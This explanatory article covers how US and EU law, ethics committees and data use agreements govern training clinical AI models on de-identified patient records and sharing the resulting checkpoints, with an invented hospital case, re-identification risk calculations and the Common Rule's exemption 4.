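# Data access governance for clinical AI research: ethics exemptions for de-identified records and limits on releasing model checkpoints

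## How patient records become trained clinical models

Data access governance for clinical AI research is the set of laws, committee reviews and contracts that hospitals, universities and data repositories use to control who may train medical AI models on patients' records and who may then have the models. Most of this work is secondary research, meaning research on information first collected for another purpose, such as treatment or billing. Most of the rules exist because the patients came to hospital for treatment and did not sign up for a study.

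This invented example follows the usual route from patient records to a trained model. Northgate, a teaching hospital in the United States, removes names and other identifiers from fifteen years of records and deposits the records in a repository. A university team gets a copy, trains a model to predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and publishes a paper. A few months later, a second team that doubts one of the results asks for the model.

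The process involves four decisions, made by different bodies. Northgate decides whether the records count as de-identified under the federal health privacy law. The university's ethics committee, or the office that works for it, decides whether the project needs ethics review under a federal research regulation. The repository decides who may have the data under its own contract. The fourth decision is who may have the model, and it is the least clear because the first team holds the file but may have signed away the right to share it. Approval at one stage does not guarantee approval at the next, so a project that needs no ethics review can still be refused the data.

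### What the hospital has on file

An electronic health record (EHR) resembles a long ledger more than a doctor's narrative. MIMIC-IV, a research copy of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, has tables of prescriptions, each medicine administered, laboratory measurements, bacterial cultures, clinicians' orders, transfers between wards, and the diagnosis and procedure codes used for billing (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). For intensive care patients, it also includes fluid intake and output and whatever staff charted at the bedside. Nearly every row includes a time.

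The free-text notes in patient records come as a separate companion dataset, which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to Brown University. A program can remove identifying details from a laboratory table by dropping the columns that hold them, but it has to search the whole of a note, because a detail such as the name of a patient's daughter can appear in any sentence.

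Johnson and colleagues left the data uncleaned so that researchers would work with what a real hospital produces, and they warn of implausible values.

### Taking the names out

Northgate must comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) when it shares patient records. According to the federal health department, HHS, the law's Privacy Rule limits how health plans, data clearinghouses and most care providers may use or disclose information that identifies a patient. The rule does not apply to de-identified information. Northgate can de-identify records either by deleting 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert document that the risk of someone recognizing a patient is very small.

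According to HHS, a hospital may always disclose records for research once they qualify as de-identified, but HIPAA does not require it to. Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) lists only two mandatory disclosures: to patients who ask for their own information, and to the health secretary when the department investigates compliance. HIPAA therefore gives researchers no right to anyone's data, even when it has been de-identified. Whoever holds the records can attach conditions to their release, and these conditions account for most of the restrictions that research teams encounter.

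De-identification of the Boston hospital's data replaces patient identifiers with random numbers and shifts every date into the years 2100 to 2200. The offset differs from patient to patient but stays the same within one patient's history, so two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart in the dataset. Two patients who both appear in 2130 may have come in years apart, and the only clue to the real date is a three-year band such as 2020–2022. The data remain useful for training a model because the order and spacing of each patient's events survive, but they are poorly suited to studying how care changed during the spring of 2020.

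### A place to keep the records

Northgate's repository is invented but clearly modeled on PhysioNet, an online platform for medical data, software and machine-learning models. The MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology runs PhysioNet with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Much clinical AI research relies on PhysioNet and MIMIC-IV, the best-known of its hospital datasets.

This history begins in 1975, when researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital started to digitise electrocardiograms, which they planned from the outset to share. Merchant's *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* recounts that they expected fewer than a dozen requests when the tapes were ready in 1980, but mailed about 100 copies over the next decade. The database consisted of 48 half-hour recordings in which the team had labelled every beat, according to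 Clifford's *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models* (2026). A CD-ROM followed in 1989, and about 400 copies of it went out by the end of the 1990s. PhysioNet put the collection on the internet in 1999.

Other large collections followed elsewhere. *Assessing the Evolution and Influence of Medical Open Databases on Biomedical Research* (2026) highlights UK Biobank, which launched in 2006 and holds genetic and health information on half a million British participants, and the Cancer Imaging Archive, which opened in the United States in 2011.

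PhysioNet now reports more than 250,000 registered users in over 180 countries, and more than 49,000 articles since 2001 that refer to its resources. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, the collection has over 400 datasets, most of them added after 2020. Thomas Heldt, an MIT professor who works on the platform, says that people in health-related machine learning and AI now dominate its user base.

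MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people who came to the Boston hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The other 223,452 account for 546,028 hospital stays, and the dataset also records 94,458 intensive care stays. The PhysioNet (2026) home page still listed version 3.1, from October 2024, as current in November. Despite its size, the dataset comes from a single hospital, so a model trained on it also learns that hospital's habits.

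Most of what PhysioNet hosts is open to anyone, but MIMIC-IV is under controlled access, which means the platform checks who is requesting the files before releasing them. Access is restricted because years of dated diagnoses, prescriptions and blood results describe a patient in some detail, even without a name, whereas a half-hour heartbeat recording reveals fairly little.

### The university team asks for a copy

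The team at the university now needs two answers, one from its own institution and one from the repository.

The first comes from the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people at a US institution. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. The federal regulation, set out in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The IRB can approve a project, require changes or reject it.

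That regulation is the Common Rule. It grew out of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles for research on people. Federal agencies jointly adopted the rule in 1991, and HHS now lists 21 departments and agencies that apply it to research they conduct or fund. The agencies made major revisions in 2017, and institutions have had to comply with them since January 2019.

The Common Rule applies to the Northgate project only if the project involves human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator deals with directly, or whose *identifiable* private information the investigator uses. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), research on private information that is not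 identifiable falls outside the rule. A team that receives only random patient numbers and shifted dates therefore has a good case that its project is not human subjects research.

HIPAA coverage depends on who holds the record, while Common Rule coverage depends mainly on who funds the research. HIPAA generally stops applying once the record passes to someone outside the health system. A company that uses its own money to train a model on a de-identified dataset can therefore easily fall outside both rules. The Congressional Research Service lists the training of AI on health data as an open issue for Congress under each rule, which is a reason not to treat the present arrangement as a considered policy.

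Ethics committees do sometimes review such data. For MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's own IRB reviewed the collection of the records and the creation of the dataset, waived the requirement for patient consent and approved the plan to share the data. It reviewed the resource as a whole, and could not have assessed each of the projects that thousands of outside researchers would later run on it.

The second decision is whether the repository will grant access. To become an approved user of MIMIC-IV, each person must obtain credentials from PhysioNet, take a course on research with data, and sign a data use agreement, the contract that defines what a recipient may do with a dataset. In the hypothetical project, the team completes these steps in a few weeks and downloads the files.

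### How a model learns from a list of codes

To train on Northgate's records, the team first converts each patient's record into a chronological sequence of events. An invented example is: type 2 diabetes (E11.9 in the international diagnosis codes), metformin, a creatinine result in the highest tenth, a gap of three months, an emergency visit, chronic kidney disease (N18.9). The model treats each item as a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, much as a chatbot treats a word.

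The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Given the beginning of a line, it assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Suppose it gives 2% to the kidney disease code, which did come next. The training program scores this prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the score. If the model gives the right code 5% on a later pass, the score drops to about 3.0. The program repeats this many millions of times over the records of hundreds of thousands of patients. The weights come to reflect the connection between diabetes and kidney disease because it recurs in the records; nobody writes it in as a rule. Some designs blank out codes in the middle of a line and have the model fill them in, but the arithmetic is much the same.

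The result is an EHR model, a large model trained on patients' coded histories to predict or generate later medical events. One way to forecast with it is to enter a patient's history and generate, say, 100 possible continuations. If 12 of them include a return to hospital within thirty days, the estimated risk is 12%.

When training ends, the team saves the model's weights in a file called a checkpoint, and anyone who has this file can run the model. With 100 million weights at four bytes each, the file is 400 megabytes, small enough for a memory stick. It contains numbers derived from patient records, not a table of patients. It can still retain details of particular people, because training improves the model's predictions for one person's unusual history as well as for patterns common to thousands.

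### What the team can publish

A "published model" can mean several different things, and they are worth keeping apart.

| Item | What it holds | What a second team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and summary results, such as overall accuracy | Judge the argument |
| Code | The programs that prepare the records and train the model | Repeat the training, given the same records |
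| Data | The de-identified records, or a selection with added labels | Rerun the analysis, or try another |
| Checkpoint | The trained weights | Run the model on new patients, train it further, or probe it for traces of the old ones |
| Model outputs | Predictions for individual patients, or artificial records that the model generated | Recompute the published scores |

The two terms people most often confuse are code and checkpoint. The code contains the instructions for training a model, and the checkpoint is the trained model itself. Clifford, who leads PhysioNet's annual competitions, requires entrants to submit both, and the organisers test whether retraining gives the same results. He finds it "shocking" that most of the code people post online is only the trained model, because others can do so much less with it. Teams that build models on hospital records often do the reverse, posting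 the code, which they can do without exposing patients, and withholding the checkpoint. Another team that can get the records can then rebuild something close to the published model, but it cannot examine the model that produced the paper's figures.

When the second team emails to ask for the checkpoint, the first team has to check the agreement it signed. Since April 2024, guidance on the MIMIC-IV page has said that users should treat any model or dataset derived from it as containing sensitive information, and should share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original records. This seems to cover a file of predictions for each patient as much as a checkpoint. If Northgate's repository has the same terms, the first team should not attach the checkpoint to its reply, but it can deposit the file with the repository. Members of the second team can then download it once they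 are approved users, which requires the same checks as access to the patients' records.

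## What de-identified means and how well it protects patients

Northgate's repository vets everyone who requests its records, even though the records are legally de-identified. The precaution makes sense because de-identification reduces, but does not eliminate, the chance that someone will recognise a patient. HHS guidance to hospitals describes the remaining risk as very small but not zero. The size of that risk depends partly on which of several legal standards the hospital met. These standards differ on whose ability to recognise a patient must be considered.

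### The two HIPAA methods

Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital de-identifies records by removing the 18 kinds of identifier listed in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. Most are obvious, such as names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security and medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Removing details of dates and places is a greater loss to researchers. The hospital may keep only the year of any date tied to a patient, so an admission on 9 March 2019 becomes 2019. It must put all ages over 89 into a single group. It must also remove any location more specific than the state, except that it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The eighteenth item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

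Besides deleting identifiers, the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS interprets this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital would fail if it knowingly left in a patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or released the record of a multiple birth that it knew the press had covered. Having read studies on re-identifying health records does not count as actual knowledge. HHS wants Safe Harbor to stay simple, and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has a researcher's skills. That is reasonable for a small clinic, but it lets a hospital satisfy Safe Harbor without anyone testing whether the data would withstand a re-identification attempt.

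Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgement instead of the list. Someone versed in statistical methods must conclude that the risk is very small that an *anticipated recipient* could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS does not require a particular degree or define "very small" numerically. Experts usually reduce the risk by deleting risky values, coarsening them (five-year age bands instead of ages) or altering them slightly at random. One common measure is k-anonymity, which requires each released record to match at least k people on the features a recipient could use to look someone up. HHS does not set a value for k.

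An expert can therefore approve details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact admission dates, if the recipient has little to match them against. The approval is specific to that recipient, since the same file may pose a very small risk with a university team and a larger one on a public website. The rule sets no expiry date for approvals, but some experts certify a dataset for a limited period because computing power and public sources of information keep growing.

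### Limited data sets and coded data

A limited data set is only partly de-identified, and HIPAA still treats it as protected patient information. The hospital must remove 16 kinds of direct identifier but may keep full dates, towns and whole ZIP codes, and the list has no general category covering other unique codes. The hospital may release the file only for research, public health or its own health care operations, and only under a data use agreement. The recipient must promise, among other things, to safeguard the data, to report any use that the agreement does not allow, and not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA does not require such an agreement for fully de-identified data, but repositories like Northgate's ask for one anyway.

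Coded data are records in which a number or symbol replaces the identifying details while somebody keeps a key that links the two. HIPAA permits such a code in de-identified data if it has no connection to the patient's details, as with a random number, and the hospital does not share the key. Safe Harbor does not allow a code computed from the patient's social security number, because a recipient who guesses the formula could run it on every possible number and look for a match. An expert may accept a computed code if the formula depends on a secret that the hospital never discloses.

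Under the Common Rule, data are identifiable if a patient's identity comes with them or "may readily be ascertained" by the investigator, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). The rule has no list of identifiers, and only the research team's knowledge counts.

HHS does not consider secondary research on coded data to involve human subjects if the investigators cannot readily work out who the patients are, so it matters who has the key linking the codes to patients. One way to meet this condition is an agreement that forbids the key-holder to release the key to the investigators while the patients are alive. The agreement need only last for the patients' lifetimes because the Common Rule covers only living people. The ethics committee does not have to review the agreement. If an investigator unexpectedly recognises a patient during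 the project, the work becomes human subjects research from then on and needs ethics review unless an exemption applies.

The Common Rule and HIPAA treat some files differently. In 2004 a committee that advises HHS on research ethics complained of this "odd discontinuity", giving the example of an investigator who reads old charts and records only what cannot reveal the patients' identities. The study can be exempt from most of the Common Rule and still fall under HIPAA, because notes that nobody could readily trace to a patient may contain some of HIPAA's 18 identifiers, such as a date of surgery.

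A file can also meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard when an investigator can readily tell whose record it contains. Suppose Northgate removes all 18 identifiers and sends the file to a team that, unknown to Northgate, includes a surgeon who once operated there and recognises an unusual case. Northgate has still met Safe Harbor, since it had no actual knowledge of the problem. The US National Institutes of Health seems unwilling to rely on either test alone. Its proposed changes to its policy on sharing genomic data (NIH, 2025) would require both that staff and users cannot readily ascertain identities and that the data pass one of the two HIPAA methods.

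### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data. It distinguishes pseudonymised data, in which codes replace identifiers but additional information could link the data back to people, from anonymous data, which no longer relate to an identifiable person and fall outside the law. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) gives the conventional reading that pseudonymised data remain personal data. On that reading, many records that an American hospital may call de-identified would still come under the GDPR because the hospital kept a key.

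A dispute over a failed Spanish bank has since made that reading less strict. After the rescue of Banco Popular in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then passed the comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform the people concerned. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023.

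The EU's Court of Justice reversed the lower court on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that a person's opinions necessarily relate to that person and that pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. It also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects the data, so the SRB had that duty even though the recipient saw only codes. Whether the data are personal for the recipient depends on whether it can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and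 pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling is also relevant to hospitals.

The same spreadsheet can thus be personal data for the hospital that made it but not for the university that receives it. This brings European law closer to the Common Rule, under which identifiability also depends on what the recipient can find out. A university with coded records may still be subject to the GDPR, because even without the key it may have other ways to recognise people. A long hospital history offers far more of these than a shareholder's comment does.

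Governments then argued over whether to write this approach into the law. The European Commission had proposed a new definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital rules. The EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition should set out what personal data is "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Member states dropped the change. A September compromise instead stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The governments settled their joint position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the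 existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, writes White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It is not yet law, because the governments must still negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

An invented file shows how widely the answers can differ. Northgate sends a research team one row per hospital stay, with a random patient number, sex, year of birth, five-digit ZIP code, exact admission date, and diagnosis and procedure codes. Northgate keeps the key that links the random numbers to patients and agrees never to release it. In the last two rows of the table, Northgate and the team are in Europe.

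| Test | Result for this file | Why |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Fails | It contains exact dates and full ZIP codes |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | Uncertain | An expert must judge what this team could match the rows against |
| HIPAA limited data set | Qualifies | Dates and ZIP codes may stay if the team signs a data use agreement |
| Common Rule | Probably not identifiable | The team cannot get the key or readily work out names |
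| GDPR, for the hospital | Personal data | The hospital can link every row to a patient |
| GDPR, for the team | Depends on the facts | The team may or may not have reasonable means to identify someone |

### Why a record without a name can be unique

Each of these tests depends on how many people a given description fits. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code, roughly the demographic details that Safe Harbor leaves in place, single out about 0.04% of US residents. The estimate rises to more than half for full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code. Safe Harbor's rules on dates and places therefore greatly reduce how many people these details single out, but 0.04% of some 340 million residents is still around 136,000 people.

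Those estimates leave out the medical content, which is the reason for having the dataset at all. UK Biobank makes for easy arithmetic. Suppose that its 500,000 participants' birthdays fall evenly across 30 years, or 360 months, and that half of them are women. Each combination of birth month and sex then describes

500,000 ÷ (360 × 2) ≈ 694 people.

If one participant in 1,000 has had a particular operation, the expected number of people in the group of 694 who have had it is 694 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.7.

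Even when the average is below one, some of these patients can still share their details with someone else. Consider a woman whom a colleague knows to be in the dataset and to have had the operation. Each of the other 693 people in her group has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having had it too, so the chance that none of them has is 0.999^693, or about 50%. This is the chance that her birth month, sex and operation match only her record. If the colleague also remembers the year of the operation, and such operations are spread evenly over 20 years, the chance rises to about 97%.

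Safe Harbor would have removed the birth month. With only a birth year, each group grows to 8,333 people, of whom about eight would have had the operation, and the colleague could not tell which of them was the patient. But Safe Harbor keeps the year of the operation. If the colleague also knows that year, the expected number of other matches falls to about 0.4, and the patient has about a two-in-three chance of being the only match. A dataset can therefore comply with Safe Harbor and still expose a patient to a colleague who knows part of her medical history.

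These figures all assume an even spread, with no link between age, sex and surgery, which isn't true of real patients. If older people have an operation more often, the oldest participants have more matches than the calculation suggests and the youngest have fewer. People with an unusual history for their age are the easiest to identify.

In 2026 the Guardian, with a UK Biobank volunteer's consent, found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the data using only their month and year of birth and one operation they had had. UK Biobank replied that it had seen no case of others re-identifying a participant. A test on one volunteer doesn't show how often the method would work, and the newspaper started with facts that a stranger might not have. But a relative, former partner or colleague might have those facts and could use them to learn the rest of the person's diagnoses.

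HHS answers the uniqueness argument by noting that being unique in a dataset is only the first of three conditions for linking a record to a name. There must also be a source that lists names alongside the same details, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. HHS accepts that blood pressure readings, or the minutes between doses of a drug, may be unique to one patient in a hospital, but notes that few people can access a named source that contains them. This argument holds for a stranger trying to name thousands of patients at once. It is weaker when the attacker already knows a patient, because the attacker can then match the record to what they remember about that person.

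### What researchers have managed to re-identify

Unexpected sources can also link de-identified records to names. In 2013 the geneticist Melissa Gymrek and her colleagues examined short repeated sequences on the Y chromosome in genomes that research projects had posted online without names. Fathers pass these sequences to their sons, and in many families they also pass on a surname. Public genealogy databases, which had grown since the genomes were released, held both sequences and surnames from hobbyists tracing their ancestry. The team looked up the sequences to find likely surnames, narrowed the search by age and state, and identified nearly 50 people.

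Clinical notes raise a different problem, because clues to identity can survive in ordinary prose after a program has removed every name and date. *DIRI* (Morris et al., 2024) tested this with notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The researchers ran the notes through three de-identification tools, one that followed written rules and two neural networks, and then had a language model try to match each scrubbed note to the right patient. The model matched 9% of the notes scrubbed by the most effective tool. It was matching against the hospital's own records, so the 9% measures how much identifying information was left in the text, and an outsider without a list of named candidates would do worse. Still, a tool that removes every identifier on Safe Harbor's list meets the list's requirements, even though the remaining text may contain the kind of clues the model used.

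Recordings from the body can single out a person even without any accompanying text. Hallaj and colleagues work on AI-READI, a US project that collects eye images, heart tracings, glucose readings and other data from people with and without type 2 diabetes. They coined the term "pseudo-reidentification" for recognising a pattern distinctive enough to single out one person in a dataset, without yet revealing who that person is. For example, a program does this if it can match two unnamed heart tracings to the same person. To find out who the person is, it would need a named tracing, perhaps from a smartwatch company's files.

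In the studies reviewed, programs matched data from the same person with an accuracy of up to 86% for continuous glucose monitors, 75% to 100% for electrocardiograms, and 95% to 99% for images of the retina. The ranges are wide partly because the tests differ. A 2001 study matched heart tracings to others taken during the same visit, which is easier than recognising a person years later. The electrocardiogram studies all used public databases that contained no identities, so none of them identified anyone by name. The American Academy of Ophthalmology advises against treating retinal images in research as biometric identifiers. Hallaj and colleagues explain that image quality varies between machines and that the retina changes with age, disease and treatment.

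Pseudo-reidentification is hard to classify under the legal tests. Safe Harbor bans fingerprints, voice prints and any other unique identifying characteristic, but researchers commonly treat retinal images and heart tracings as permissible. That position holds as long as "unique" and "identifying" are separate requirements, and it weakens as more companies hold named recordings of the same kind. The current Common Rule appears designed to allow for such changes. It requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable private information" at least every four years, with advice from experts on re-identification, and to assess whether any new techniques make information identifiable.

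### Rare attacks, or attacks that nobody looks for

Defenders of sharing de-identified records usually argue that attacks outside research are very uncommon. Hallaj and colleagues, who designed safeguards against the new risks, still consider re-identification by third parties unlikely and less of a danger than a breach at a hospital or insurer, where names are stored with the medical records. UK Biobank made a similar case in its reply to the Guardian. Thieves also have less motive to attack research files, because stealing an insurer's database is an easier way to get names with diagnoses.

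This defence counts only reported cases, and hardly anyone is in a position to report one. The volunteer in the Guardian's test knew about it because the newspaper had asked first. Someone who looks up a neighbour's psychiatric history in a downloaded file leaves no trace there, has good reason to keep quiet, and may have broken a contract. The hospital may not notice either, because HIPAA no longer covers the records once they count as de-identified. UK Biobank can report only the misuse it detects, and the appearance of its data in online sale listings in 2026 suggests that copies can reach people it did not approve.

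The absence of known attacks is better evidence against mass identification of patients than against a single search by someone who already knows the patient. If criminals were identifying thousands of patients from research files, some of the names would probably have appeared in blackmail attempts or online. A single search would come to light only by accident. The calculated risks are also least reassuring for this kind of search, and the most exposed patients are those with rare operations, unusual illnesses for their age or histories that have been in the news. The average risk across a dataset can be very small even when the risk to these patients is not.

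AI-READI's safeguards address part of the problem. Users log in through a system that verifies their identity, agree not to re-identify anyone, and have their names and purposes posted publicly where participants can read them. Each user's files also carry a hidden watermark, so the project can trace a leaked copy to its user. The watermark cannot detect an approved user who privately searches the files for someone they know.

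## When research on existing records needs no full ethics review

Many projects that use de-identified patient records never go before an ethics committee, so no committee weighs the risk that someone will recognise a patient. US researchers can avoid full review on two grounds, which they often confuse. If the investigators cannot readily tell whose records they have, the project is usually not human subjects research, and the Common Rule does not apply. If they can tell, the project is human subjects research, but it may be exempt from most of the rule. The relevant exemption for patient records is 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4), usually called exemption 4 or category 4, which covers secondary research on *identifiable* information.

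A team that downloads MIMIC-IV would therefore not normally need exemption 4, but published papers often claim it for data that were already de-identified. *Real-World Response and Survival Outcomes and Treatment Patterns* (Bar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used de-identified records of lung cancer patients, and its ethics statement gives both grounds for the same data. *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors* (Agapito, Ng and colleagues) used data from All of Us, a US programme that collects health information from volunteers. It reports a category 4 exemption, although the programme had already removed potentially identifying information.

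The same study can be exempt research at one institution and not human subjects research at another. In the genetic study *Common variation in meiosis genes shapes human recombination and aneuploidy*, the Johns Hopkins IRB found that the university's work was not human subjects research, while the testing company Natera handled the data under a protocol for category 4 exempt research. The classifications can differ because a company that tests patients may know their names when its university partners do not.

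One part of exemption 4 applies only if the investigator will not contact or re-identify the patients. The Common Rule sets no such condition for projects it doesn't cover, so any ban on re-identifying patients in those projects has to come from elsewhere, usually the contract for the data.

### Three questions in a fixed order

HHS recommends asking whether an activity is research, then whether it involves human subjects, and only then whether it is exempt. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online text of the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes public health surveillance by a public health authority.

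Some developers argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm isn't research in this sense. SACHRP, the health secretary's advisory committee on human research protections, accepts that argument only when nobody will use the algorithm beyond the original dataset (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). Northgate's readmission model is for future patients, so the committee would compare it to a new diagnostic test, which researchers also have to develop on a sample of people before doctors can use it on everyone else.

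A study of existing records involves human subjects only if the investigators can "readily" ascertain who the patients are. The rule does not define "readily", and *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* notes that each IRB interprets it for itself. Two universities can therefore reach different answers about the same file without either making a mistake.

If there are human subjects, exemption 4 applies when the project meets any one of four conditions, often called legs.

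| Leg of exemption 4 | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Identifiable information that is publicly available | A study of signed blog posts about living with cancer |
| Recorded without identifiers | The investigator sees identities but records nothing that leads back to them, contacts nobody and will not re-identify anyone | A researcher reads files and notes only diagnosis, age band and outcome |
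| HIPAA-regulated use | Identifiable health information, when HIPAA regulates the investigator's use of it | A hospital's own staff train a model on its full records |
| Federal data | Information the government collected for other purposes, studied by or for a federal agency under federal privacy laws | An agency analyses its own benefit claims |

Institutions differ in how strictly they read these conditions. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* treats data as public only if anyone can get them without special permission, which seems to rule out data that PhysioNet releases only after an identity check. Under the second condition, Pittsburgh does not let researchers keep a code linking their notes to patients, even temporarily. A team that wants to add next year's readmissions to the same patients' rows needs such a code, so it cannot rely on this condition.

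The HIPAA provision is the most useful one for training models because researchers can keep the identifiers. But it covers only the "use" of information, which under HIPAA means use inside an organisation the law covers. Sending the information outside is a "disclosure". SACHRP's *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4)* explains that officials chose the word "use" deliberately, so that the exemption would not apply to patient records held by recipients HIPAA does not cover. Northgate's staff could rely on the provision, but a university computer science department that HIPAA does not cover could not. The committee advised that two hospitals could use it for a joint project if HIPAA permitted the transfer between them.

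Exemption from ethics review does not remove HIPAA's separate consent requirement. The hospital still needs each patient's written authorization or a waiver from an IRB or a privacy board, a committee that can rule on HIPAA waivers. To grant a waiver, the committee must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the team could not practicably do the research without the waiver or without the information. The team must also have plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as soon as it can, and must promise in writing not to reuse the information improperly.

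The 2018 version of the rule also expanded exemption 4, which had covered only existing data, to include records that hospitals have yet to create (UNC, *Final (Revised) Common Rule*). A team can therefore plan to keep updating a model with records from next year's patients. *Our Theater of Anonymity* (Meeder and Doerr, 2025) reports that IRBs are moving medical chart reviews and large health data projects from expedited review to exemption 4. In expedited review, a single experienced IRB member can approve a low-risk study, but the study must still meet the rule's standards, including those on consent, whereas exemption 4 has no consent requirement.

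### When no exemption fits

Suppose the computer science department needs patients' names to link Northgate's records to a register of deaths. The data are identifiable and not public, the team must record the names, and HIPAA does not regulate the department. An IRB therefore has to review the project, and the team must obtain consent unless the IRB waives it.

To grant a waiver, the IRB must find that the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. It must also find that the team could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver will not adversely affect patients' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, patients must get more information afterwards. Practicability is easy to show for a study of 300,000 past patients, many of whom have moved or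 changed their telephone numbers.

A patient's earlier refusal can block the waiver. The 2018 rule introduced broad consent, in which people agree to future research before it is planned in detail. If a hospital asks for broad consent and a patient refuses, an IRB cannot later waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable records, but it can still do so if the hospital never asked. This gives hospitals a reason not to ask, even though the provision was meant to give patients more say.

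### Who makes the decision

The Common Rule does not specify who decides whether a project is exempt or outside the rule. According to *What Is Human Subjects Research?*, training material from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, the institution's IRB office or research protection programme usually decides. The full committee does not need to meet.

HHS's *Exempt Research Determination* recommends against letting investigators decide alone whether their research is exempt, because they have an interest in the answer. But HHS does not forbid it, and suggests that institutions could use a checklist or web form that lets researchers begin as soon as they submit it. Agapito and colleagues went through an "exempt self-determination process" at the University of California, Irvine. Such a form works well if its questions have clear yes-or-no answers, but it isn't always clear whether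 a researcher could readily identify the patients. HHS keeps the final say over research that it conducts or supports.

Some institutions go beyond the federal rule. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page, Marymount University requires IRB review of any AI research, with or without human subjects, though most projects may qualify for exemption.

### Four cases

The university team downloads Northgate's de-identified records to train its readmission model. This is research, but for the reasons given earlier it probably doesn't involve human subjects, in which case the team doesn't need exemption 4. That could change if the team adds to the data. The current rule also covers investigators who generate identifiable information, and the team might generate some by matching the records to news reports of road accidents. It would then need an IRB's approval, or an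 exemption, before starting the matching.

**A chart review by hospital staff.** Two Northgate cardiologists want to read the charts of 2,000 heart failure patients. They will see names, so the project involves human subjects. If they record only details that nobody could readily trace to a patient, the second part of exemption 4 applies. If they keep medical record numbers to add later admissions, they can use the HIPAA part. Either way, they probably also need a HIPAA waiver. In 2004 SACHRP told HHS that seeking a waiver for a study that needs no IRB review was an unnecessary burden and did little for patients' privacy.

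Pittsburgh's IRB refuses the HIPAA waiver if the data are unrelated to the lead investigator's patient care duties. A data scientist there would instead get the records from an "honest broker", someone independent of the study who extracts them and keeps any key linking the codes to patients.

Northgate sends the university coded records and agrees never to release the key. Under HHS's interpretation, explained earlier, this is not human subjects research. HHS counts anyone involved in conducting the research as an investigator, but the Northgate database manager who holds the key can supply the data without becoming one. If the manager also helps interpret the results or becomes a co-author, the project has an investigator who can identify the patients, and HHS considers that work human subjects research even if the university receives no more data. A team that wants to offer its data supplier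 authorship should decide this before the project starts.

A university team is training a language model on discharge summaries that a program was supposed to de-identify. A student checking a sample finds a patient's full name. The team now knows whose record it is, so the project needs IRB review unless an exemption applies.

A university outside HIPAA cannot rely on the HIPAA provision. The second provision might apply if the team deletes the name, records nothing that could be traced to the patient, and does not contact the patient, but an IRB could reasonably object that the team already has an identifiable note in its files. The cautious course is to stop using the notes, tell the IRB office and Northgate, and ask for a corrected copy.

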